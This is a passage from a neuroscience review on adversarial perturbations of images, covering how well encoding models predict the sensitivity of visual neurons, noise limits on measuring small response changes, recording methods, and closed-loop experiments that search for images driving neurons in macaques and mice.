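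Perturbations that strongly affected the standard model they came from mostly had little effect on other standard models or on the robustified models. Perturbations from the robustified models transferred better, though they still worked best on the model they came from.

This test covers only one direction per model. For a fuller comparison, McNeal and Ratan Murty used the Jacobian, a table of gradients with one row for each voxel. Here it has 50 rows and 150,528 columns. Multiplying this matrix, J, by a small perturbation gives the predicted change in all 50 voxels:

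Δr ≈ Jδ

A standard calculation, the singular value decomposition, then finds the direction in pixel space that changes the 50 responses most in total, the direction at right angles to it that changes them next most, and so on. The 50 directions found in this way span the model's perturbation subspace. To first order, a change at right angles to all of them has no effect on any of the 50 voxels. McNeal and Ratan Murty compared the subspaces of two models with three measures, each of which runs from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical):

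- The absolute cosine between the two models' most sensitive directions.
- The share of one model's most sensitive direction that lies within the other model's subspace, computed as the squared length of its projection.
- The average cosine of the principal angles between the subspaces, which measures how well all 50 directions line up.

All three measures were low for the standard models, and the cosine between their most sensitive directions was near zero. The robustified models overlapped more with one another but only modestly with the standard ones. Even a modest overlap can be meaningful in a space this large, since two unrelated subspaces of this size would score about 0.0003 (50/150,528) on the projection-based measure.

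The near-zero cosines mean that the 14 models' directions are nearly at right angles to one another. If they were exactly at right angles, the squares of their cosines with any other direction, including the brain's true gradient, would add up to at most 1. The root-mean-square cosine would then be at most 1/√14, or 0.27. An experimenter who attacked one of these standard models, chosen at random, could therefore expect at most about a quarter of the possible effect in the brain, even though all 14 models had passed the usual test of accuracy. The calculation is approximate, because the directions are not exactly at right angles and brains are not linear, but it shows that a model can predict responses to clean images well and still be a poor guide to the brain's worst-case image.

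### Are robustified models closer to the brain?

McNeal and Ratan Murty also increased ε separately for each model until its own predicted response changed by a fixed amount, then tested how well the images transferred. The robustified models needed much larger perturbations, which transferred well, especially to other robustified models. Noise of the same size did not have this effect. People could also interpret the changes. Images optimised to raise or lower the face region's response became more or less face-like, and in those optimised to raise the scene region's response, people became parts of the background. The standard models reached the same predicted change with noise that nobody could interpret.

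McNeal and Ratan Murty's conclusion that robustified models are sensitive in a brain-like way is plausible, but they made no new brain recordings, so nobody in the study saw a perturbed image in a scanner. Models can also agree with one another and still be wrong about the brain. Some of the agreement among the robustified models may come from their shared architecture, since they were all versions of ResNet-50, while the standard models had many different designs.

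Calling standard models fragile also assumes that the brain barely responds to changes people cannot see. The IT recordings by Guo's group are evidence against this for individual sites. The changes in response might cancel out across the neurons in a voxel, but nobody has checked. In slides for a talk on the study, McNeal sketches how the response might grow with ε and labels the brain's true sensitivity as something "we don't know yet".

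Some evidence from neurons favours robustified models. Before their main experiment, Guo and colleagues compared versions of ResNet-50 with different amounts of adversarial training to choose a base for their model of IT. They used three criteria. Two of these, similarity to IT and accuracy in predicting its responses, were measured using recordings for 12,000 clean images. For the third, they optimised perturbations on the networks' own units, without fitting any readout, and measured how strongly the perturbations affected real IT neurons. The same layer of the same network, trained at ε = 2, scored best on all three criteria. The perturbation test appeared to separate the candidates more clearly than the tests on clean images. These results support using robustified networks to design the stimuli, but they do not show how close even the best network comes to the neurons' worst case.

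### The most sensitive change is not always the most noticeable

The Jacobian gives equal weight to changes in every direction of the response, but a brain has to detect each change against the noise of its own neurons. A large change in a noisy direction may carry less information than a small change in a direction with little noise. *Adaptation of retinal discriminability to natural scenes* (Ding, Lee and colleagues, 2024) accounts for this noise with a model of the salamander retina that reproduces the cells' average responses and their noise, including the noise that cells share.

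From the model they computed the Fisher information matrix, which in its simplest form is

F = Jᵀ Σ⁻¹ J

where Σ describes the size of the noise in each cell and how it is correlated between cells. The leading eigenvector of F is the small image change that the cells' responses distinguish best from the original. For many images, this change lay on either side of an edge, brightening one side and darkening the other, as if the edge had moved slightly. It also stayed much the same when Ding and colleagues allowed only natural-looking changes to the image. This resembles the meaningful perturbations from robustified networks more than the noise from standard ones. Like those perturbations, however, it is a property of a fitted model, and the group did not test it with new recordings.

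### How models do on unfamiliar images

An attack also tends to move an image away from those used to fit the encoding model. The perturbed image stays very close to a photograph in pixel values, but the attack moves it as far as possible in the features that drive the model's prediction. The model then has to extrapolate, which encoding models do badly even without an attack.

*Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Generalization Capabilities of DNN-based Encoding Models* used the large macaque dataset described earlier, most of which comes from IT, to measure this problem. For each recording session, the researchers sorted the images by a simple property such as contrast, saturation or hue. For example, they fitted the readouts on the lower three-quarters of the range and tested them on the top quarter. For comparison, they also held out a random quarter of the images, as most studies do.

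All eight networks they tried did much worse. The model kept 66% of the explained variance it had achieved on the random quarter in the best case (images with a high colour temperature) and 20% in the worst (highly saturated images). According to the published abstract, the ranking of the networks also changed drastically from one kind of shift to another. The best model for familiar images may therefore not be the best for unfamiliar ones.

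The researchers could partly predict the failures from how far the test images were from the training images. They used the features of a standard network to find the training image most similar to each test image, then averaged the distances. Predictions tended to be worse when the average distance was larger, with a rank correlation of −0.45 across all the splits by image property. An adversarial image designed to change such features a lot would presumably also count as distant, but the benchmark did not include adversarial images.

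Models fitted to human brain responses to natural photographs also predicted responses to artificial images less well. In *A 7T fMRI dataset of synthetic images for out-of-distribution modeling of vision*, Gifford, Cichy and colleagues (2026) scanned the eight people whose brain responses make up the dataset McNeal and Ratan Murty used. The participants viewed 284 artificial images, such as noise, single words, spiral gratings and altered scenes. Predictions were worse in both early and late visual areas. The researchers corrected for differences in measurement noise, so noisier scans do not explain the drop.

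Artificial images also showed differences between models that photographs did not. On photographs, models based on AlexNet, an early convolutional network, and models based on a newer vision transformer differed by at most 10 percentage points of explained variance, and the AlexNet models explained more variance in the early visual areas. On artificial images, the transformer models explained more in both early and late areas, by up to 25 points.

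*Effectively robust models better explain brain data on out of distribution stimuli* (Choksi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a conference abstract, compares 70 networks. Networks that more closely resembled the brain's later visual areas also coped better with unfamiliar images, but only when the researchers measured the resemblance with brain responses to synthetic pictures rather than natural ones. Brain responses to clean photographs, even in large collections, may therefore be a poor guide to which model an experimenter should attack.

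### Checking a model's gradient against a real one

Researchers have measured gradients directly in the retina and compared them with a model's. In *Context-dependent selectivity to natural images in the retina* (2022), Goldin, Lefebvre and colleagues placed isolated retinas from mice and axolotls on a grid of 252 electrodes and flashed natural images at them. They showed a few of the images repeatedly, each time with a different faint checkerboard on top. For mice, the checkerboard had 72 by 72 squares, which reduces the number of unknowns from 150,528 to 5,184. Using an isolated retina also prevents eye movements and changes in attention from affecting the recordings.

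For each cell and image, the researchers averaged the checkerboards, giving more weight to those that had produced more spikes. This average estimates the gradient, the small change to the image that would most increase the cell's firing. They detected a gradient for 443 of 634 mouse cells and 48 of 50 axolotl cells.

In about 14% of the mouse cells, the gradient changed sign between images. Such a cell fired more when its part of one image became brighter, but also when its part of another became darker. A worst-case perturbation for one image can therefore have the opposite effect on another, so even a perfect gradient measurement for one image cannot be relied on for another.

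Goldin and colleagues also fitted two models using only the responses to clean images. One was a linear filter followed by a fixed nonlinear function, and the other was a small convolutional network. For the mouse cells whose gradient changed sign, the network explained 60% of the explainable variance in the responses to new clean images, and the simpler model explained 43%. The simpler model could not reproduce these sign changes because it predicts a gradient of the same shape for every image. The network's gradients closely resembled the measured ones.

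Clean recordings can thus be enough to get a gradient roughly right, at least in the retina. The researchers blurred each measured gradient and fitted a smooth blob to it before making the comparison, so they tested whether the model had the right location and sign, but not whether it had the fine pattern of pixels on which many adversarial perturbations depend. IT cortex is about six processing stages further into the visual system, by the count of Guo's group, and its neurons respond to much more complicated features, so a model has more ways to get that pattern wrong.

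## What limits the recording of a small response change?

Even with a perfect model of a neuron, an experimenter would have to show the attacked image to the animal and detect the difference in firing. A small difference is hard to detect because a neuron's firing varies between presentations of the same image. The display, the animal's eyes and the electrodes add further errors.

### Noise from one presentation to the next

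Guo and colleagues counted the spikes from 70 to 170 milliseconds after the image appeared. In that window, a recording site in IT that fires 200 spikes per second on average in response to a clean image would give 20 spikes on average, but one presentation might give 16 and the next 23. The usual first approximation of this variability is Poisson noise, for which the variance of the count equals its mean. Here the variance would be 20 and the standard deviation about 4.5 spikes.

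Suppose a perturbation changes the average count by d spikes. The experimenter shows the clean and the perturbed image n times each and subtracts one average from the other. Each average has a variance of about 20/n, so the difference has a variance of about 40/n. A common standard is to accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and ask for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real change. To meet it, the change must be 2.8 times the standard deviation of the difference, which gives

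n = 2.8² × 40 / d² ≈ 314 / d²

Detecting a change of one spike therefore takes about 314 presentations of each image, and detecting a change of five spikes takes about 13. Gaziv and colleagues used 20,000 to 22,000 presentations, a day's recording, to fit each of their models. With 20,000 presentations, an experimenter could test about 32 pairs of images for a one-spike change, or about 770 pairs for a five-spike change.

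The table gives the smallest change that meets the standard and the average absolute change that an experimenter would measure if the perturbation had no effect.

| Presentations of each image | Smallest detectable change (spikes) | Average apparent change with no real effect (spikes) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.5 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 5.6 | 1.6 |
| 40 | 2.8 | 0.8 |
| 314 | 1.0 | 0.3 |

Experiments on monkeys rarely show an image anywhere near 314 times. Guo's group showed each image at least twice, and showed a subset of 100 images ten times at three sites. Gaziv's group typically used 40 presentations. The IT recordings behind *Unsupervised changes in core object recognition behavior are predicted by neural plasticity* used between 25 and 50. *The unbiased estimation of the fraction of variance explained by a model* reanalyses V4 data with as few as three presentations.

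Large datasets for fitting encoding models use even fewer repeats of each image. Papale, Wang and colleagues published responses to more than 25,000 natural images from macaque V1, V4 and IT in *An extensive dataset of spiking activity*. The monkeys saw most of the images once and a test set of 100 images 30 times each, according to *A modular semantic-structural pipeline for visual decoding from primate spiking data*. This design suits model fitting because a model usually learns more from a new image than from a repeat.

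The Poisson calculation probably underestimates how many presentations are needed. Neighbouring neurons often fluctuate together, which makes the spike count at a site more variable, and if the variance is twice the mean, the experiment needs twice as many presentations. Neurons that fire slowly are also harder to test. Detecting a 5% change takes 314 presentations at a site that gives 20 spikes per presentation, but 3,140 for a single neuron that gives two.

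Researchers therefore select sites with reliable responses. Gaziv's group implanted two or three arrays of 96 electrodes in each monkey and used about ten sites per experiment, mainly those with the most repeatable responses. They usually required a correlation of at least 0.3 between responses to single presentations of the same images. At a site with a correlation of 0.3, noise accounts for about 70% of the variance in single responses. Detecting a change of one standard deviation of that site's normal range takes about 37 presentations, close to the 40 the group used. Selecting sites makes the experiment feasible, but the results come from the most reliable sites and may not hold for the rest of IT.

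### How noise exaggerates sensitivity

Adversarial sensitivity is an average of absolute differences, so noise in either direction counts as a change. With two presentations of each image, the example site would appear to change by 3.6 spikes on average even if the perturbation had no effect. A real change of one spike would raise this figure only to about 3.7. Testing more images does not remove the error, because the average still converges to a value that is too high.

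The error is large on the scale that researchers use to compare neurons with artificial networks. In the experiment by Gaziv's group, one site responded to clean images with 54 to 294 spikes per second. The group treats a site's full range as about four standard deviations, so one standard deviation is about 60 spikes per second, or six spikes in the counting window. An error of 3.6 spikes would therefore give this site an adversarial sensitivity of 0.6 even if the perturbation had no effect on it.

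One remedy, used by Guo's group, is to count each difference as positive if the response moved in the direction the model predicted and negative if it moved the other way. Random errors then cancel over many images. With 42 images shown twice each, the number per site on that group's last day, an average change of about 1.9 spikes would be detectable at the example site, although the effect on any single image would remain uncertain.

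Another remedy is to square the difference and subtract the part due to noise. On average, the squared difference equals

d² + 40/n

and the experimenter can estimate the second term from the spread between presentations. Gaziv and colleagues made a correction of this kind when they measured side effects on sites that a perturbation was supposed to leave alone. Without it, noise would have produced apparent side effects even if the perturbation had worked perfectly.

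Searching for the worst-case perturbation also biases the estimate of its effect upward. If an experimenter tries 100 perturbations that have no effect, shows each image twice and keeps the perturbation with the largest measured increase, that increase would average about 11 spikes at the example site. Showing the selected image again and using only the new responses removes this bias.

### From the image file to the retina

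A perturbation of size ε = 1, spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, changes each value by about two-thirds of a grey level in an 8-bit file. Because the file can store only whole levels, rounding would turn each change into a full level and increase the perturbation to ε = 1.5. At ε = 0.7, each change would be less than half a level, so rounding would erase the perturbation.

Rounding does less harm to real perturbations because they are uneven. If the changes follow a bell curve with a total size of ε = 1, rounding erases about 55% of them and enlarges many of the others. The total size grows by about 9%, but the part along the intended direction barely changes. The rounding errors behave like random noise, which has little effect on a neuron. An experimenter can avoid the problem by searching only whole-level changes or by using a display with finer steps.

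On a typical monitor, light output also rises with roughly the 2.2 power of the pixel value, so one extra level adds about five times as much light at a value of 200 as at 50. An encoding model fitted to responses recorded with one display indirectly accounts for this relationship. But if the display's settings drift, or another laboratory uses a different screen, the animal sees a different perturbation from the one the search found.

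The eye then blurs the image. Guo's and Gaziv's groups showed images about 8 degrees across, at 28 pixels per degree. One degree is roughly the width of a little finger at arm's length. The finest pattern such an image can hold alternates light and dark pixels, giving 14 cycles per degree. A monkey looking straight at a pattern this fine can see it at high contrast, but the eye's optics weaken fine patterns more than coarse ones, and vision is less sharp away from the centre of gaze. Much of a faint, pixel-by-pixel perturbation may therefore never reach the cortex.

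Display errors are faults in the experiment, but blur in the eye is part of the animal's visual system, so any protection it gives against adversarial stimuli is real. The blur still complicates comparisons with an artificial network, which receives exact pixel values.

### Changes in the animal and the electrodes

Gaziv's group stopped a trial if the monkey's gaze moved more than 2.5 to 4 degrees from the central dot, which is 70 to 112 pixels on an image 224 pixels wide. Monkeys usually hold their gaze much more steadily than that, but even a tenth of a degree shifts the clean image and the perturbation together by about three pixels on the retina. Many IT neurons tolerate such shifts when they respond to an object, but their response to a fine perturbation may depend more on its exact position. If so, averaging over different gaze positions would weaken the measured effect. Experimenters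 can use eye tracking to discard trials with large shifts, or design perturbations to work at several positions.

Neurons also respond less strongly to an image that the animal has just seen, an effect called adaptation. If the perturbed image always followed its clean version, adaptation could look like an effect of the perturbation. Both groups showed all their images in random order, and in the experiment by Guo's group, an average of 25 minutes separated a clean image from its perturbed version.

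A long gap leaves more time for the animal's attention, tiredness or thirst to change, and all three can affect how strongly visual neurons fire. If the response at the example site falls by 5% because the monkey has become less attentive, the loss is one spike, which equals the smallest change considered above. Random ordering keeps these fluctuations from consistently favouring one version of the image, but it does not remove the noise they add. It also does not help if the perturbation itself attracts the animal's attention.

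Finally, an electrode may move relative to the tissue and pick up different neurons. Gaziv's group recorded responses on one day, designed the images overnight and tested them the next day, so a site had to respond similarly on both days. *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Generalization Capabilities of DNN-based Encoding Models* reports that the sites in its macaque dataset kept stable preferences across sessions, although the researchers still fitted a separate model for each session. But a site's response to a tiny perturbation could change even if its preferences among photographs stay stable, because that response could depend on exactly which neurons the electrode picks up. Repeating a few perturbed images every day would show whether the response has changed.

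### What each recording method can show

No current method records many neurons for a long time, with millisecond timing, in every visual area. The table compares the main options, using figures mostly from two publications. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) surveys recording methods across species. *Large-scale high-density brain-wide neural recording in nonhuman primates* (Trautmann, Hesse and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of the Neuropixels probe made for monkeys. The probe is a thin silicon needle covered with recording sites.

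| Method | What it records at once | Time resolution | Recording length | Areas reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronic electrode arrays | Typically up to 256 channels | Milliseconds | Sessions of several hours, over months or years | Cortex near the surface |
| Neuropixels probes (monkey) | 200–450 neurons per probe | Milliseconds | About 3–4 hours per session | Most of the macaque brain |
| Two-photon calcium imaging (mouse) | 75,000 neurons, or up to a million at lower speed | 0.1–0.5 seconds | Over an hour per session, for days or months | The top 0.6–0.8 mm of cortex |
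| Functional MRI | The whole brain, with tens of thousands of neurons per cubic millimetre | About 10 seconds | Sessions of an hour, usually 10–20 hours per person | Whole brain |
| EEG and MEG | Combined signals from very large groups of neurons | Milliseconds | Hours, or days for EEG | Mainly the outer cortex |
| Electrodes in human patients | Up to hundreds of neurons | Milliseconds | Depends on treatment | Depends on treatment |

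Chronic arrays currently suit this work best because they stay in place while researchers fit a model, design images and test those images on later days. However, surgeons cannot move the arrays after implantation, and the arrays sample only a few hundred points at a fixed depth.

Neuropixels probes reach more neurons and deeper areas. The monkey version has 4,416 sites along a 45-millimetre shank, and the experimenter chooses 384 of them to record at a time. With one probe in each of two face-selective regions of IT, Trautmann's group recorded 1,127 units (single neurons or small clusters) in one session. They estimate that a two-hour session yields data that would have taken about two years to collect with single-wire electrodes. The probe typically drifted 2 to 15 micrometres during a session, but its sites are close enough together for software to follow a neuron as the tissue moves.

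Recording time is limited because experimenters usually remove the probe after each session, which leaves three or four hours for the whole experiment. At the pace of the experiments by Gaziv's group, about 0.3 seconds per image including pauses, 20,000 presentations for fitting a model take 1.7 hours. Testing 50 clean images and ten perturbed versions of each, with 40 presentations per image, takes another 1.8 hours. The total is 3.5 hours, not including time to compute the images or repeat failed trials.

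Existing Neuropixels datasets contain many neurons but few repeats of each image. In *Triple-N Dataset*, which covers IT, five macaques saw each of 1,000 natural images four to eight times. *An Expanded Triple-N Dataset Reveals Hierarchical Dynamics and Cross-Species Correspondence* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) added 8,794 reliable units from V1, V2 and V4, recorded in 19 sessions. Together, the recordings could help researchers follow a disturbance from one area to the next, but only if they repeat the experiment with perturbed images.

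In two-photon calcium imaging, a laser microscope detects a protein that glows when calcium enters an active neuron. Researchers can find the same neurons again on later days, which suits a closed-loop experiment. One project recorded about 75,000 neurons in mouse visual cortex over 14 sessions in six days, nearly 20 hours in total. But it captured only 6 to 10 frames per second, so a 100-millisecond response lasts about one frame. The glow is also an indirect and often slow measure of firing. The glow from GCaMP7f, a widely used protein, takes about 60 milliseconds to reach half its peak and 150 milliseconds to fall by half.

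Recording more neurons at once makes each cell's signal noisier, because the laser spends less time on each cell. It also slows imaging, to about two frames per second for a million neurons. Recordings with the highest neuron counts are therefore of little use for detecting a small change in any one neuron. In macaques, the inferior temporal cortex (IT) is also much harder to reach with a microscope than the surface of mouse cortex, because it lies deep in the brain.

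Functional MRI covers the whole human brain without surgery, so it can show whether an adversarial image changes the average activity of a region. But opposite changes within a voxel can cancel out, so researchers could mistake a strong disturbance of the population code for robustness. The blood-flow signal also takes about ten seconds to rise and fall, which is too slow to show the order in which visual areas respond.

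EEG, which measures voltages on the scalp, and MEG, which measures the brain's magnetic fields, track the timing of brain activity more precisely than fMRI. They could show whether the response to an adversarial image starts to differ from the normal one early or late. But EEG locates activity to within a centimetre at best, and it combines the signals of millions of neurons, so it cannot show which of them changed.

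Electrodes implanted in human patients can record single neurons, and the patients can also report what they see. Surgeons place these electrodes for medical reasons, so researchers cannot freely choose the brain area. Mineault and colleagues note that such recordings from human visual cortex are rare, though work on visual implants for blind people may produce more.

### Recording time and the growth of neuron counts

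Mineault's group estimates that one Neuropixels session is long enough to fit a good encoding model for macaque V1, but that V4 would take about seven to nine sessions. The group made no estimate for IT, and testing perturbations takes extra time.

Sharing data between animals can reduce the recording time needed to fit a model to a new animal. In the mouse study by Wang's group, a model core trained on eight other mice needed 16 minutes of recording from a new mouse to perform as well as a model trained on 76 minutes from that mouse alone. A similar reduction in monkeys would leave much more of a session for presenting perturbed images repeatedly.

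Mineault's group estimated from 151 papers that the number of neurons researchers can record at once doubles every 5.2 years for electrodes and every 1.6 years for calcium imaging. The group used a language model to search about 44,000 abstracts for large recordings, checked the results by hand and combined them with earlier databases. If growth continues at these rates, electrode recordings of 10,000 neurons will be common by 2035, and imaging will reach about 10 million. *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* (2026) gives a longer doubling time of about seven years for electrical recordings. It also lists physical limits on further growth, including heating, light damage and the wiring of electrodes.

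Recording more neurons would help researchers study a population code, but would not make each neuron less noisy. Testing 1,000 neurons separately at the 5% level would produce about 50 false positives if the perturbation affected none of them.

Averaging over neurons reduces the noise if the perturbation changes all their responses in a known direction, but the neurons' shared fluctuations limit the gain. Suppose every neuron in a group fires 20 spikes, a perturbation adds one spike to each, and the noise in any two neurons has a correlation of 0.1. Simple averaging can then reduce the variance at most tenfold, however many neurons the probe records. The experiment would still need at least 31 presentations of each image.

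## How does a closed-loop experiment search for such images?

A perturbation optimised on an encoding model may affect the real neuron much less than the model predicts. In a closed-loop experiment, the experimenter shows the perturbed image to the animal, adds the recorded response to the data and refits the model, so the next search starts from a better estimate of the neuron's gradient. Neuroscientists first used such loops to find images that make a neuron fire as strongly as possible. Guo and colleagues later adapted the method to small changes in photographs.

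### The loop step by step

For one recording site and a size limit ε, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Show the animal clean images and record the site's responses.
2. Fit an encoding model f to these responses.
3. Take a new batch of clean images. For each one, use projected gradient descent on the model to find the perturbation within ε that most changes the predicted response.
4. Show the animal the clean and perturbed images in random order, and record the responses to both.
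5. Refit the model on all the recordings so far, including the responses to perturbed images.
6. Return to step 3, and stop when the measured effect no longer grows.

In step 3, the search maximises

|f(x + δ) − f(x)|, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

At the clean image, this expression does not determine whether the search should raise or lower the response. Guo's group therefore ran two searches for every image, one pulling the predicted response towards 1,000 and the other towards −1,000. Both targets lie far outside the range of real responses, so each search changes the predicted response as much as it can. The group kept the perturbation with the larger predicted effect.

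In step 5, the refit minimises the sum, over all images, of

[f(x) − r(x)]² + [f(x + δ) − r(x + δ)]²

where r is the recorded response. If the model predicted a much larger effect than the researchers measured, a good refit lowers the prediction for that perturbation, and the next search turns to other directions. The loop is thus a form of adversarial training that uses recorded responses as its targets. Because the model uses the same features for every image, a correction learned from one photograph can also improve its gradients at others. Without this sharing, the experimenter would learn about one direction at one image at a time.

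The loop can start without any recorded responses to clean images. Guo's group began with a pre-trained network whose readouts had random weights, and attacked it to perturb 1,000 photographs, one from each ImageNet category. These first perturbations were poor guesses, but the neural responses to the perturbed and clean photographs gave the group its first data for fitting.

Errors can enter at every step. If the clean images are too few or too similar, the model learns little about features they rarely contain. The model may also predict responses to clean images well but have the wrong gradients, as must have happened with many models in the brain-scan study. The search can get stuck at a poor solution. During recording, noise can hide a real effect. If an electrode then starts to pick up different neurons, the refit combines data from two different sets of neurons.

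The stopping rule is the hardest step to interpret because the measured effect may level off either when the attack has found the neuron's worst case or when the model cannot represent whatever the neuron responds to. Running a second loop with a different base network would help distinguish these explanations. If the second loop levels off at a larger effect, the first had not reached the worst case. If both level off at the same value, the worst case may be close, although two networks can fail to represent the same features.

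### Three experiments from 2019

The method grew out of three experiments published in 2019, none of which limited how far an image could be from a clean photograph.

Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, recorded from area V4 of macaques. According to *How well do models of visual cortex generalize*, a later study that reuses the recordings, three monkeys saw 640 greyscale pictures of objects such as faces, chairs and planes, each placed on an unrelated natural background. Each picture appeared between 31 and 51 times, enough to measure fairly small differences. Bashivan and colleagues modelled each site with features from AlexNet and used the model to synthesise new patterns. These patterns pushed the targeted sites beyond their naturally occurring firing levels. The researchers also tried to control whole groups of sites independently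 of one another, with success that they describe as "not yet perfect".

*Inception loops discover what excites neurons most* (Walker, Sinz and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar experiment on mouse V1. The researchers used two-photon imaging to record more than 2,000 neurons in each of five mice, which viewed 5,000 photographs once and another 100 ten times. Overnight, they trained a small convolutional network on the responses. Because mice do not hold their gaze on command, one component of the model corrected for eye position. Another adjusted for pupil size and running. For each of 150 neurons per mouse, the researchers then started from random noise and changed the image step by step to raise the neuron's predicted response.

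On later days, they showed the mice these images alongside the best images according to a linear version of the model. Of the 750 target neurons, 569 responded more strongly to the image from the full network. The difference was statistically significant for 228 of them, while ten neurons responded significantly more to the linear model's image. In one mouse, 114 of 150 neurons also responded more strongly to the synthetic image than to the best matching patch from 5,000 new photographs.

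The first comparison probably overstates the advantage for V1 as a whole, because Walker's group considered only neurons that responded reliably and that both models predicted fairly well, then chose those for which the full network beat the linear model by the widest margin. They also ran the loop only once. They proposed further rounds with images close to the best one, which would have brought the method closer to a search for small perturbations.

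In the third experiment, Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019) used the firing of neurons in macaque IT, instead of an encoding model, to guide the search (*Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*). Their image generator was a network that turns a list of 4,096 numbers into a picture. According to *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity*, a later study with the same type of generator, such a network can draw a huge variety of contours, spots, colours and textures, as well as shapes that resemble objects.

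Each run began with 40 images of random grey textures. The monkey saw each image for a tenth of a second, and the researchers ranked the images by the firing they produced. The lists of numbers behind the ten best images went unchanged into the next generation. The researchers made the other 30 lists by mixing and randomly altering the old ones, favouring those that had produced more firing. A run lasted up to 250 generations and took one to three hours.

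In 45 of 46 runs, the response to the synthetic images changed significantly, and the average rise was 25 to 84 spikes per second, depending on the monkey. Responses to a fixed set of reference pictures, mixed in throughout, stayed stable or fell slightly, so a general rise in the neurons' activity cannot explain the result. Ponce and colleagues also report that evolved images could drive neurons more strongly than images optimised on neural-network models, so the models of the time evidently missed some of what IT neurons respond to.

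Evolutionary search does not need gradients, so it also works on a system that nobody can model well. The researchers checked the method on units of an artificial network, where most evolved images produced more activation than any of 1.4 million photographs. In *XDream*, Xiao and Kreiman (2020) then tested it on many more artificial units, because equivalent tests on real neurons would have taken far too much recording time.

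### What a size limit changes

In all three experiments, the search could replace the whole picture. If the pixel values of a 224 by 224 colour image have a standard deviation of 0.2, the image lies about 78 units from uniform grey on the ε scale, and typically about 110 units from an unrelated image with the same brightness and contrast. A search limited to ε = 1 can cover less than 1% of the distance to the unrelated image.

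Walker's group gave all the synthetic images the same average brightness and contrast, so that none could evoke a stronger response merely by being more vivid. This fixes how far each image is from uniform grey but doesn't restrict its content. A strong response to such an image shows what kind of image excites the neuron, but it is little evidence of how stable the neuron's response to a particular photograph is.

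The limit also makes the search much harder for a method without gradients. Evolution has to rank images by their effect on firing. Random textures differ enough for this to work even with one presentation each, but small random perturbations do not. In the earlier examples, such a perturbation changes firing by about 0.1 spikes per second, while the noise in a single presentation is about 45 spikes per second. The first ranking would be almost pure chance, so evolution could not use it to find better images.

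The image generator also cannot reproduce every photograph exactly from 4,096 numbers. An experimenter could instead evolve a faint pattern and add it to the photograph, but would have to start again for every photograph and site. On its last day of recording, Guo's group tested 882 perturbed images at each size. Evolving that many at 10,000 presentations each would take about 20 days of uninterrupted viewing for a single size. With a fitted model, the same recordings can be used for all the photographs and sites.

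Random controls also have to match the optimised perturbation in size, because large random changes can disturb a neuron considerably. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (2026) starts from the image that most excites a neuron and looks for quite different images that excite it almost as much. Its controls were copies of the best image altered in random directions, by less than any of the designed images differed from it. They produced only 55% as much activity as the designed images.

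### Choosing the base network

Optimising an image on a standard network tends to fill it with fine noise. Walker and colleagues reduced this noise by averaging the gradients of four separately trained copies of their model, blurring the image after each step and weakening the fine detail in the gradient. This produces cleaner images of what a neuron prefers. In an adversarial search, however, the blurring could remove the faint, detailed patterns the neuron is most sensitive to.

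A robustified network produces much less of this noise and needs no such measures. Guo and colleagues suggest that this may be why they could control neurons with much smaller changes than earlier experiments used. They also found that the layer most similar to IT was deeper in networks with more adversarial training, so an experimenter has to choose the layer and the training together.

A robustified network may be insensitive to fine patterns that the neuron responds to. The search would then never generate those patterns, so the animal would never see them and refitting could not correct the mistake. A safer design would mix perturbations from a standard and a robustified network in the same session. Even if most of the standard network's perturbations had no effect, a few strong responses would reveal a weakness in the neuron that the robustified network's perturbations had missed.

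### Overnight or within the session

Guo's group refitted its model every night for six days, while Gaziv and colleagues fitted theirs once, overnight. One night is long enough to retrain a whole network and compute thousands of attacks, but the experimenter then has to record from the same neurons the next day.

In the mouse experiment, Walker's group had to find the same 150 cells again under the microscope. Each day they took a detailed three-dimensional image of the tissue, aligned the recordings with it and matched every target cell to the nearest cell from the other day. They repeated the matching with several such images and kept the pairs that occurred most often. To check the matches, they compared responses to the 100 repeated photographs across days and found that matched cells responded similarly. They also moved the monitor to centre the recorded area's field of view on the screen,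 to within about 2.5 degrees. This is accurate enough for large shapes but coarse for a finely detailed perturbation.

Updating within the session largely avoids the matching problem. In the experiment by Ponce's group, one generation of 40 images took only 8 to 12 seconds of viewing, not counting pauses and reference pictures. The drawback is noise, because the search has to rely on very few presentations. Carrying the ten best images over to the next generation helps, since an image that ranked high by luck is measured again and will probably drop out.

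*Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* describes 2026 experiments that ran two searches in parallel in macaque V1, V4 and IT. Each search used a different image generator, and the same neuron's responses guided both. The monkeys saw each image once, with images from the two searches randomly mixed, so a drop in attention or a shift in the electrode would affect both searches alike. The same design would suit comparing a standard encoding model with a robustified one.

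Experimenters could also combine the two schedules. They could refit only the readouts during a session, since this takes little computation, and leave the slower retraining of the core until night.

### How many neurons, and which directions

When each site gets its own attack, as in the experiment by Guo's group, the number of images grows in proportion to the number of sites. Aiming one perturbation at many sites saves recording time, but the experimenter must then decide what counts as success.

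The simplest target is the average response across recording sites. Ponce and colleagues evolved images for all the sites on an array of up to 32 electrodes at once, and the average rose in all three monkeys. The average can rise even when many sites do not increase their firing. The share of sites that did was 61% in one monkey, 93% in another and 99.5% in the third.

Gaziv and colleagues used a more precise target. Write Δ for the list of predicted changes at all the sites, and u for the pattern of change that the experimenter wants, scaled to length 1. Their search makes

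Δ · u

as large as possible and penalises any other change in the population beyond a fixed budget. Some budget turned out to be necessary, because the model found no effective perturbation when the researchers allowed no side effects at all. This target suits the control of neurons. To measure the population's robustness, an experimenter would instead maximise the total length of Δ, measured relative to the noise at each site, without choosing a pattern in advance.

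If an experiment always tests the perturbation that the model rates highest, the animal's responses will reveal which directions the model overrates, but seldom which it underrates, because those are rarely tested. Part of each session should therefore go to directions that look unpromising. Gaziv's group did something similar with target patterns. It ranked 637 possible patterns by how strongly the model predicted each could be produced, then tested the eight most promising and the two least promising in three experiments, and ten from across the ranking in a fourth. Another option is to train several copies of a model, as Walker's group did, and test the perturbations for which the copies' predictions differ most.

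### Starting from a large shared model

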